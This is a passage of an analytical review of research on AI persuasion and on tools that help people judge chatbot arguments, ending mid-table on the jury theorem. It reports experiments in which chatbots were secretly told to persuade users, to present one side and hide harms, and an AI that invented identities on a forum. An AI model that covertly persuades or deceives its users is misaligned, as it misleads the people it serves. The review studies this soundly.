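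Encouragingly, this suggests that an AI persuader under a truth constraint can leave people about as well informed as an ordinary chatbot would. But Luettgau and colleagues do not report how far people moved toward the side the AI had to argue for, so it may have persuaded hardly anyone. The AI argued for each side about half the time, so any movements in opposite directions would cancel out in the average opinion.

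The knowledge score has a similar weakness. For example, someone might rate each of four statements about immigration 4 out of 7 before an AI persuades her that immigration should fall. The ratings below are invented, but the statements and answers come from the trial.

| Statement | Correct answer in the trial | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing asylum seekers costs over £8 million a day | True | 4 | 5 |
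| Recent European migrants paid more in tax than they received in benefits | True | 4 | 3 |
| Most migrants struggle to speak English | False | 4 | 5 |
| Migrants from outside the EU bring a net economic benefit | False | 4 | 3 |

Her average rating is still 4 for the true statements and 4 for the false ones, so her knowledge score hasn't changed. Yet she now believes whatever supports one side, true or false. Researchers would have to score each side's statements separately to detect this.

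Few experiments seem to measure both persuasion and knowledge in the same people. The Chinese vaccine trial by Hou and colleagues measured both knowledge and willingness to vaccinate, but did not randomly assign which side its chatbot argued. Liu and colleagues did assign sides at random and measured both persuasion and accuracy, but they tested people only on the question the AI had just argued about. On such a test, someone who repeats the AI's answer scores the same as someone who understands it. The large British experiments on policy measured people's opinions and how much they felt they had learned, but did not test what they knew.

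A fuller experiment would randomly assign the AI a side on the weedkiller and record how far the gardener's belief moved. It would then quiz her on the evidence for both sides and ask about a chemical the AI had not mentioned. If she knew only the studies that favoured the AI's side, and drew the wrong conclusion about the new chemical, the AI would have persuaded her without teaching her much toxicology, even if its side was correct.

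## Experiments on helping audiences judge AI arguments

People who can't tell from a conversation whether a chatbot is right might be able to with help. Researchers have tried a second AI that argues the other side, warnings about persuasion, labels on AI-written text, and buttons for checking answers. Telling the AI to be accurate also helps, as does giving people feedback on its past answers. Most of these experiments measured success as a drop in persuasion or trust, but a drop is only an improvement if it is larger for false claims than for true ones.

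### Discernment and general doubt

Discernment means accepting true claims and rejecting false ones, whereas general doubt lowers belief in both. Suppose an AI persuader moves readers 12 points toward whichever side it argues, and picks its side by coin toss. Two warnings could each cut its average effect to 6 points in different ways. One makes readers doubt everything equally, which halves the effect of every argument. The other makes readers ignore arguments for the false side but leaves the effect of arguments for the true side at 12 points.

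| | Shift when the AI argues for the truth | Shift when it argues for a falsehood | Persuasive effect | Accuracy gain if the AI is right half the time | Accuracy gain if it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Warning that causes general doubt | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Warning that causes discernment | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 10.8 |

In an experiment that measured only persuasion, the two warnings would look identical. Using only false claims wouldn't solve the problem, because a warning that made people doubt claims in general would still look successful.

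General doubt helps when a chatbot chooses which side to argue by coin toss. If readers halve every shift in their beliefs, the rise in average squared error falls from 0.0144 to 0.0036. But if the chatbot is right nine times in ten, the same doubt halves what readers learn. The gardener would need to know which kind of chatbot she is using to decide how much to doubt it.

### Two AIs on opposite sides

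In theory, rival advocates protect an audience only under fairly strict conditions, such as each having room to present all the evidence. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested whether they help Americans with strong views about COVID-19. The researchers surveyed 650 people and chose 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. These "judges" decided whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. The researchers took the right answers from scientific articles, which the judges could not see.

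In some sessions, a judge talked to one copy of GPT-4o, which argued for a side chosen at random. In others, two copies argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question either one. The AIs could cite web pages, some of them unreliable, and the AI that argued alone was instructed to put winning above honesty.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
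|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were about 10 points more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. The difference was 15 points for judges with mainstream views and about 5 points for sceptics, though the difference for sceptics could be due to chance.

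A single adviser reduced accuracy the most when it argued against the judge's first answer. Accuracy in these sessions fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. Judges who started out wrong switched 75% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth, while judges who started out right switched only 51% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. But nearly two-thirds of the judges had started out right, so more judges switched away from the right answer than to it.

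When an adviser argued against a right answer, mainstream judges gave it up about 60% of the time, compared with 39% for sceptics. The two groups corrected wrong answers at similar rates (78% and 72%). People who trust mainstream science may also be more willing to trust a text that cites studies, but with 34 people in each group this is only a guess.

Debate also improved calibration. The average squared error of the judges' confidence fell from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate and rose from 0.266 to 0.335 after a single adviser. A judge who reported 50% confidence in every answer would have an error of 0.25, which is slightly worse than the judges' result after a debate and much better than their result after a single adviser. Debate seemed to protect unsure judges most. Those with initial confidence of 40% or less gave up a right answer 12% of the time after a debate and 41% of the time after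 a single adviser.

A serious weakness of the comparison is that the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two set-ups. All 68 judges did the single-adviser sessions first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore had more practice and were probably more careful, though they started with about the same accuracy. Some of the 10-point difference may come from this selection.

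An early version of the paper tested climate claims only with AI judges. The published version reports a 4 to 10% advantage for debate among human judges across COVID-19 and climate claims, so the advantage on climate claims was presumably closer to 4%.

Debate's value also depends on how reliable a single adviser would be. The paper's figures imply that judges were right 84% of the time when a single adviser argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. If people responded the same way to a more reliable adviser, they would do as well with it as with a debate once it was right about 70% of the time. With an adviser that was right 90% of the time, they would be right about 79% of the time. Debate is therefore most useful to people who have no idea whether their chatbot is arguing for the truth.

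### When both sides mislead or one is stronger

In each of the COVID-19 debates, one of the two AIs was right, and both were the same model. So these debates can't show how well people judge arguments when both sides mislead with true statements or when one side argues much better.

An opponent can expose paltering only if it knows about the missing evidence and gains by mentioning it. Suppose all the studies of a chemical were too short to detect slow-growing tumours. One AI is trying to convince the gardener that the chemical is safe and the other that it is dangerous, so neither has much reason to tell her that nobody knows which is true.

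Experiments suggest that debate can mislead an AI judge when both sides are wrong. Elasky and Nakasako had an AI judge assess solutions to programming problems. When GPT-5 took both sides and both of its solutions were wrong, the judge's verdicts were right only 11% of the time after a debate, compared with 62% when the AIs did not argue with each other. They suggest that the judge sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concludes that one of them must be right. That is true for a true-or-false question, so the danger is greater with open questions, such as which of several weedkillers is safest.

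*When does debate help a weak judge?* describes similar tests on code and logic problems. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and when the judge responded to the criticism by checking the answer instead of taking the critic's word for it. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, so a short rebuttal might be nearly as useful as a long debate. But a model can check a line of code more easily than the gardener can check a finding about mice, so she may just take the critic's word.

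The COVID-19 researchers also varied the debaters' strength in tests with AI judges. The verdicts depended partly on this and on who spoke first, though debate still gave more consistent results than a single adviser. None of these experiments tested how human judges respond when a strong AI argues the false side against a weak AI arguing the true one. AIs that make more claims tend to be more persuasive, so a model that makes three times as many claims as its opponent might win whichever side it argues.

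### Warnings about AI persuasion

A warning is much cheaper than a second AI. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning on 3,208 Americans in two experiments, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. The warning stated that language models can make honest mistakes, that someone can prompt them to persuade, and that they "may present information in a biased or selective way". Participants then talked with an AI that usually argued against their starting view. In one experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and in the other, 1,216 discussed one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5.

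The warning cut the movement in people's opinions by 48% across the two experiments, with a 95% interval from 37% to 60%. On a 100-point scale, the general warning reduced movement by about 1.8 points in the housing experiment and 3.2 points in the other, where the result was just short of statistical significance.

The percentage may understate how well the warning worked. People who give extreme answers tend to give milder ones when asked again, and the AI always argued against extreme answers. Some of the change in unwarned participants' answers would therefore have happened without persuasion, and the warning could not have prevented it.

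In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the AI would take. This made no detectable difference, although an assigned side is a good reason to discount the AI's case. Perhaps people respond to a warning by being more careful in general and don't work out what the assignment implies.

Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning also reduces persuasion by accurate AI, but say future research should. The political questions had no agreed right answers, so the drop in persuasion could reflect discernment, general doubt or both. Participants' trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, which could be chance, and Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning was at least partly targeted. This is weak evidence, because people can still trust chatbots in general while discounting everything written by the one they are talking to, including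 the parts that are true.

The closest evidence on accurate AI comes from *Just the Facts* (2026), which examined why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Among participants who were told that the AI would try to persuade them, belief still fell by 9.1 points. The estimated effect was 1.8 points smaller than in the basic version, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimated probability that the AI kept at least half of its effect was 97% or higher.

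So a warning roughly halved political persuasion, while a notice about persuasion hardly weakened the debunking of conspiracy theories. Discernment would produce this pattern, but the two projects also differed in topic and wording. *Just the Facts* told people that the AI would try to persuade them, which is less alarming than hearing that it may be biased. A fairer test would give everyone the same warning and randomly decide whether each person's AI argued for the truth.

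Campaigns that inform people about generative AI risk creating general doubt. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) found that such information made people find news less believable. If the news is accurate, this may leave them worse informed.

### Labels on AI-written text

The EU's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content, and members of the US Congress have proposed similar rules. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested how such a label affects a message's persuasiveness. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read a message by GPT-4o about one of four policy questions, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. The researchers picked issues on which few people have firm views. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others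 that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

The messages raised support for the policies by 9.7 points on average. The effect was 0.1 points larger with the AI label than with no label, and 1.0 point smaller than with the human label. Both differences could be due to chance, and the margins of error rule out the AI label reducing the effect by more than about 2 points compared with no label. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Among participants who saw the AI label, 95% believed it, so the results can't be explained by people missing the label. Older participants responded somewhat less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

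Earlier results were mixed, according to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research. In one experiment, people rated arguments as less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI, and in another, people disliked vaccine messages with an AI label. Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a political text don't necessarily match how much it changes their views, which may explain much of the disagreement. Their label also called the model an "expert", which could have offset some of the distrust a plain label would cause.

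A label with a stronger effect might not have been an improvement. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in the messages, so a label that halved the messages' effect would have made people more doubtful of accurate text. The experiment didn't include false messages, so it didn't test whether a label helps people reject them.

There is little reason to expect an AI label to help audiences judge a chatbot's arguments, because a chatbot that is usually right would carry the same label as one that works for a weedkiller manufacturer.

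### Tools for checking answers

A check, unlike a label, can bring in evidence from outside the conversation. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose a question from a list, and the assistant gave a false answer, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some participants got a chattier assistant than others.

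Liao and Sundar also varied the help people got in judging the answers. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Another had to click a button to check the answer before going on, a third could click it if they wished, and a fourth had no way to check. According to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State University report (McVerry, 2026), people found the chattier assistant more credible even when its answers were absurd. Nearly half of those who could choose to check did so. Trust fell only among people who clicked, not among those who saw just the icon, and people who clicked were also less likely to accept the false claims.

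People who chose to click may already have been suspicious, in which case the button had less effect than it seems. Making everyone click avoids this problem, but users might start clicking without reading, as many do with cookie notices. Also, because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether the button helped people tell true answers from false ones or just made them distrust all health advice.

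In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard questions. A chatbot's first answer was right for three of the questions and wrong for the other three. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The chatbot answered the Anopheles mosquito, but the correct answer was a tigress in Champawat. Participants could search the web or ask other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

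Most people either always checked the chatbot's answers or never did. Of the participants, 82 opened a source other than an AI for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong, so nothing in its answers seems to have alerted them. How much they trusted chatbots in general mattered more.

People who checked by opening more ordinary web pages were not detectably more accurate. Those who consulted another AI were more accurate, mainly when the first chatbot was already right. Both findings are only associations, because people chose what to consult. Yazan and colleagues had designed the questions so that search results were confusing, and the gardener might do better with a health agency's page that answers her question directly. But they cite five experiments in which searching online made people more likely to believe false news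 stories.

People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected its answer more often, whether it was right or wrong. More trusting people accepted both right and wrong answers more often. These two effects roughly cancelled out, so they were about as accurate overall as less trusting people. People also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was friendly, opening with "Amazing question!" and using emojis.

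Familiarity with AI came closest to predicting who could tell when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong. People who said they knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong and not detectably worse when it was right. Because they rated their own knowledge and may have differed from the others in many ways, this doesn't show that a course on chatbots would have the same effect.

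## Evidence from everyday use of chatbots

In almost every experiment described so far, researchers chose the topic and made sure that a conversation about it took place. In everyday life, people choose what to ask a chatbot and can stop when they get bored. There is much less evidence about how persuasive AI can be under those conditions. The best of it comes from a field experiment that ran from June to October 2026.

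### Eight weeks with a hidden persuader

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion with their own chatbot app. The app offered web search, a voice mode and a choice of two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For four weeks, participants used the app for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, so that they would get used to it and trust it.

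The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for eight weeks. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had a secret instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, only when the conversation already touched on something like jobs, money or taxes, and only "as a natural continuation, not a lecture". Another 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end they had one conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it comes up easily in talk about everyday matters.

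Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. If answers to a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month are reduced to yes or no, these effects are equivalent to 1 percentage point for the covert persuasion, which could be due to chance, and 21 points for the open conversation.

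The effect was small partly because many participants never saw the message. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the covert chatbot had seen it mention basic income. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story and some suggested topics to everyone's app, which gave the chatbot more chances to bring it up. Even so, 40% never encountered the subject, and the chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations.

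The message also had little effect on the people it reached. Velez and colleagues estimate that people's views moved by 0.068 standard deviations if the chatbot argued its assigned side to them at least once. Users whose earlier conversations had offered many openings got more than twice as many persuasive messages as users with few openings, but they were no more persuaded. The sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in a typical open one. AI persuaders seem to succeed largely by making many claims, and they can't make many in a passing remark.

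Users with the covert chatbot were slightly more likely than other users to call their chatbot biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it about as much as other users trusted theirs, and sent about as many messages.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. A company could make its chatbot try harder to persuade users, but then more of them would notice and perhaps leave, and outside auditors could compare the chatbot's answers over time.

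The tenfold difference partly reflects when the researchers measured each effect. People rated basic income minutes after the open conversation but possibly weeks after a covert remark. If the open conversation's effect faded as fast as those in the 2025 British experiments, it would fall to about 0.14 standard deviations within a month, roughly four times the covert effect. Velez and colleagues cancelled a second survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's effect lasted.

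Other features of the experiment could have made the covert effect larger or smaller than in real life. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, which gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them than it would normally get. But the researchers gave the chatbot only a mild written instruction and did not train it to persuade, and participants knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive material.

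### Someone who wants an answer

The gardener's conversation about weedkiller differs from both the covert and open conditions. She raises the subject herself, so the message is certain to reach her, and the whole reply is about it. Unlike most people in the open condition, who recognised that the AI was trying to persuade them, she has no particular reason to suspect that it has taken a side. The main result is therefore weak evidence of how much a biased answer would change her opinion.

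A pilot that Velez and colleagues ran on the same app in July comes closer. They paid 4,423 participants to discuss social media with one of two versions of the chatbot, assigned at random. One version had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health. It was told to cite evidence of benefits, not to volunteer any harms, and to word its web searches to find favourable studies. The other version was told to give a balanced account.

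| Persuasion | Topic | Compared with | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, in passing, for eight weeks | Basic income | Ordinary chatbot | 0.034 |
| Hidden, in a conversation about the topic | Social media and mental health | Balanced chatbot | 0.17 |
| Open, in a conversation about the topic | Basic income | Conversation about autumn | 0.36 |

The topics and comparisons differ, so the table gives only a rough idea of where someone like the gardener might fall. The pilot's effect dropped to 0.10 after three weeks and was too small to distinguish from zero after nine.

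Agreement that scientists consider social media harmful to mental health fell by 0.19 standard deviations, one of the largest changes, and was still about 0.1 lower eight weeks later. A chatbot that presents only one side of the research can apparently also distort its users' picture of scientific opinion, which Anderson's method for lay people relies on. However, the pilot can't show that these users moved away from the truth, because researchers do disagree about social media and the balanced chatbot had instructions to emphasise that the evidence is mixed. The analysis was also not preregistered.

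Most people who ask a chatbot an expert question use one that hasn't been told to take a side. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) studied such conversations about inflation. In July 2026, they randomly divided about 4,000 Americans into four groups. One group read the actual past rate of inflation, another talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about what inflation meant for their spending and saving, a third did both, and the last did neither.

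People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally told them to cut back. This changed how their expectations of inflation affected their planned and actual spending. Their understanding of economic concepts and their uncertainty about inflation stayed largely the same. They followed the AI's advice without learning much economics, as a patient might follow a doctor's. Whether that was sensible depends on whether the advice was good for them.

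An AI adviser can also impress people without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or got no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the groups. A donation depends partly on what a person cares about, which they know better than any adviser, so a chatbot's answer about toxicology might have more influence.

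### What people ask about

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026), the largest study of political chat logs, covers 4.30 million public conversations from 2023 to 2025. Zu used language models to classify the users' messages and found political content in 3.9% of conversations, even though the definition included questions about court rulings, benefits and official forms. Users asked for information, drafted texts and worked through documents far more often than they stated opinions. After the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, political messages from American users became more opinionated and more extreme, but not much more common.

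These logs are not a representative sample. About three quarters of them come from a free service whose users had agreed to let researchers publish their chats, and another set contains conversations people chose to share. Someone with an embarrassing symptom might avoid using the service or sharing a chat. Zu also classified only what users wrote, so the study can't show whether the replies persuaded anyone. A question about whether a weedkiller causes cancer would not count as political unless the user also mentioned a ban or a regulator.

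More recent records show a similar pattern. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, and that only about 0.01% contained a request for advice on how to vote. Politics, public policy and social issues together accounted for about 5.75%. A small share can still amount to many messages. Zu reports that ChatGPT users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so a question that made up one message in ten thousand would have come up 1.8 million times a week.

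In surveys, people report asking chatbots about health much more often than about elections. About a third of American adults in KFF's poll had asked about health, while *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% had asked about the midterms. An AP-NORC poll from October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. The two election figures are compatible because the second includes people who only planned to use AI and may include tools other than chatbots.

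Many more people see AI answers in search results without opening a chatbot, and they may not have decided to consult an AI. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of American adults come across such summaries at least sometimes.

Trust is harder to summarise because the surveys' questions differ. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), a Pew survey of 3,488 adults, found that 60% were uncomfortable with the use of AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Yet Yam found that satisfied users turn to chatbots for such tasks, including diagnosing themselves and understanding their lab results. Perhaps most of the people who are uncomfortable do not use chatbots this way. A person can also ask a chatbot first and still want a doctor to make the final decision.

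People who are least able to check a chatbot's answers may trust them a little more. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports slightly higher trust among people without regular access to medical care. It also reports that use has grown most among first-time users and people aged 45 and over.

Users notice some mistakes. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of those who get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes. Readers can often catch a mistake in the news because they have already heard the story elsewhere. They are less likely to catch one on an expert question, such as tumour rates, so a similar survey about expert questions would probably produce a lower figure even if the answers were no more accurate.

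### Reaching people and what it costs

Political scientists often follow John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Researchers who run survey experiments pay people to receive the message and measure only whether they accept it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the monetary cost of both steps.

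Researchers first compared Claude models with videos of people arguing for the same policies, including real campaign advertisements, and found them about equally persuasive. In one experiment, both raised support for a policy on college fees for immigrants by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. The researchers then tried three ways of getting people to talk to a chatbot and compared the cost with that of unskippable YouTube advertisements.

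| Method | Cost per viewing or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through unpaid invitations on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through invitations that offered $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, with paid survey participants | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The last column is the cost of one viewing or conversation divided by the chance that it wins a vote. For the unpaid invitations, that is $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74.

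The chatbot's apparent advantage comes from the third column. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey experiment would survive in the real world. The experts' median answer was 14%, but Chen and colleagues used the lowest, 1%, to be cautious. For the chatbot, they assumed the whole effect would survive. If the median answer is right, an advertisement has a lasting effect of 0.7 points and a persuaded voter costs about $7, far less than for any of the chatbots. Chen and colleagues acknowledge they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since people paid to chat may be easier to persuade or more willing to engage. The estimates are therefore weak evidence that chatbots are the cheaper method. They also predate today's more persuasive models.

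The response rates don't depend on that assumption. Of the 8,253 people who saw the invitation offering a dollar, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing that invitation to half of all American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes.

The effect of a campaign on average opinion is roughly the share of people it reaches multiplied by the lasting effect on each of them. If 10% of adults had one persuasive conversation and 1.9 points of its effect lasted, as in the contests between AI and human persuaders, average opinion would move by 0.19 points on a 100-point scale (0.10 × 1.9). At Chen and colleagues' response rate, it would move by less than 0.02 points.

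This arithmetic is reassuring about an operator who wants to change a whole country's average opinion, but less so about expert questions, because the people whose beliefs matter often consult the chatbot without being prompted. A weedkiller manufacturer only needs to reach people who are wondering whether its product is safe. An average shift of 0.19 points could consist of 1.9 points for one person in ten or 19 points for one in a hundred. The second case could do more harm if the people affected are the ones who spray the chemical.

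### The missing effects

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI were as persuasive in the real world as in experiments, its effects should be visible by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet they lost badly, and the polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign had a chatbot text voters, and only 1.7% replied. Foreign influence operations have done no better. In OpenAI's first report on groups that used ChatGPT for propaganda, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread.

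Tadepalli's explanation is that persuasion is easier in experiments because participants have agreed to pay attention and treat the AI as a trustworthy source. Simon similarly considers persuading people easy but getting their attention hard. The field experiment and the response rates reported by Chen and colleagues support both views.

The election results are weaker evidence. Most of the money went on advertisements, which are not conversations, and a party can lose for many reasons even if its advertisements help a little. A polling error of four points could easily hide an effect of a fraction of a point. OpenAI can report only the influence operations it caught, so any that worked by staying hidden would be missing from its list.

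Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks that real-world effects look much smaller than experimental ones, but is less sure what to conclude. Researchers may not bring out everything the models can do, partly for ethical reasons. OpenAI had people rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, and the ratings placed it at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers in Zurich secretly used the same model to run accounts on the real forum, the accounts did better than about 98% of real users at changing minds. They invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, which no ethics board would normally allow. The Zurich result looks like a counter-example to Tadepalli's claim, but it also fits the two-step account, because people on that forum have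 asked to hear the other side.

Small effects spread across many people would also be very hard to detect. Two opinion polls, one before and one after the 0.19-point shift in the example, would each need about 390,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it, if answers had a standard deviation of 30 points. Velez and colleagues were just able to detect a covert effect with 2,566 people only because they had assigned the chatbots at random and measured each person's opinion several times beforehand.

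Two polls would miss a small shift in opinion, but that is no evidence that one has happened. Someone who believed in a large hidden effect could use the same argument to explain away any null result, but it works only for small effects. If chatbots were moving whole populations by ten points on questions that pollsters ask regularly, the polls would show it.

Tadepalli looked for effects in politics, where votes and frequent polls provide some check. Pollsters rarely ask about expert questions, though. For example, nobody regularly surveys what gardeners believe about weedkiller. If most people consult the same few chatbots, researchers also have no obvious unaffected group to compare them with. Chatbot companies could create one by giving a random sample of users differently worded answers, as Velez and colleagues did on their own app, but the companies would need their users' consent.

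## Effects on public deliberation about policy

Public deliberation is the exchange of reasons among citizens and officials before a collective decision. Before a council votes on whether to ban a weedkiller, it might hear from toxicologists and read residents' letters. Chatbots could affect the decision even if they hardly change average opinion, for example by leading many people to make the same mistake or by changing who writes to the council.

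### Citizens choose aims and experts advise on means

Few residents have time to learn toxicology before the vote. Christiano (2012), in *Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens*, argues that they don't need to. In his view, citizens should choose a society's aims and the trade-offs among them, while experts and officials work out how to achieve those aims and what the consequences would be. Residents would decide how much inconvenience a small reduction in cancer risk is worth, and toxicologists would estimate the reduction.

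Christiano leaves the choice of aims to citizens partly because people come to understand their own values and interests in everyday life, without special study. Scientific theories are also less likely than choices of aims to favour one part of society, so an equal say in them matters less.

The councillors are not toxicologists either, but Christiano thinks that a councillor can make truth-sensitive decisions without understanding the science. He calls a decision process truth-sensitive if it does not disregard the best available science. Experts rule out the theories that few of them support, and the councillor chooses among the rest. She may not be able to say why her choice is better than the other acceptable theories.

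On Christiano's account, the gardener's trust in the experts is reasonable only if some of them share her aims, rival parties and interest groups have their own experts, and experts who make clear errors lose reputation or influence. The account also relies on chains of people whose knowledge overlaps enough that someone at each step can translate claims and object to them. A toxicologist can explain most of a study to a policy analyst, who can explain much of it to a journalist, who can explain some of it to the gardener.

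A chatbot can explain the study directly to the gardener, at whatever level she likes and perhaps better than the journalist would have. But nobody else sees its answer, so no analyst or toxicologist can object to a mistake in it.

A resident may ask a chatbot whether the council should ban a product. Any direct answer includes a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which in Christiano's account is for her and the other residents to make. If she treats the whole answer as expert advice, she lets the chatbot make that judgement for her, even though she was qualified to make it herself.

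### Learning in deliberative polls

Deliberative polls are a useful comparison for experiments on AI persuasion because their organisers try to make opinion change depend on learning. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) describes the first one. In April 1994, 301 people from a random British sample spent a weekend in Manchester discussing crime. They received a balanced briefing booklet beforehand, talked in small groups with trained moderators, and questioned experts and politicians from the three main parties. They answered the same questions about policy before and after.

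Average opinion changed significantly on 35 of 52 questions. On a five-point scale, support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19, while support for the death penalty stayed the same. The share of people who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50% to 80%, and the share who knew that it had more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined rose from 20% to 58%.

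Luskin and colleagues then checked whether people who knew more also changed their opinions more. They grouped most of the policy questions into five topics. On four of these, people who got all seven factual questions right at the end had moved further in the direction of the overall shift than people who got none right. The difference was 7% to 10% of the scale, which is large compared with average shifts of 3% to 6%. Simple conformity doesn't seem to explain the changes, because opinions within the small groups became more alike in only 53 of 100 comparisons.

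The check has weaknesses. It uses people's final scores, so someone who already knew the answers counts as having learned a lot. Luskin and colleagues chose this measure because people who start near full marks on a short quiz can't improve much. The poll also had no randomly assigned control group. The two facts people learned most often both suggest that Britain already imprisoned many people, so the quiz can't show whether participants learned an equally good case for the other side.

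Later polls gave mixed results on whether gains in knowledge explain changes in opinion. Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, compared 348 people who attended a three-day event near Brussels with a control group of 729. The attendees became more liberal on immigration, greener and more pro-European, but neither gains in knowledge nor any of four other explanations accounted for this satisfactorily. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions* describes an Australian poll on becoming a republic in which gains in knowledge did drive the change in opinion.

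A change of opinion is not a reliable sign that people have learned something, even after a weekend of balanced discussion, and it is still less reliable after a 14-minute conversation with an AI that argues for one side.

### When many people ask the same adviser

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a large group can be right much more often than its members. His jury theorem assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and that voters make their mistakes independently.

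Suppose 1,001 residents vote on whether the weedkiller causes cancer, and each is right 55% of the time. The majority is right if at least 501 of them are. The probability of this is the sum, for every k from 501 to 1,001, of

C(1001, k) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45¹⁰⁰¹⁻ᵏ

where C(1001, k) is the number of ways to choose which k residents are right. The sum is about 0.999, so the majority is right about 99.9% of the time.

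Now suppose all the residents ask the same chatbot, which is right 90% of the time, and vote as it advises. Each resident is right much more often than before. But they are all wrong on the same occasions, so the majority is right only 90% of the time. The chance of a wrong decision has risen from less than one in a thousand to one in ten.

Most of this damage occurs even if only a minority follow the chatbot and the rest still judge for themselves:

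| Residents who follow the chatbot | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
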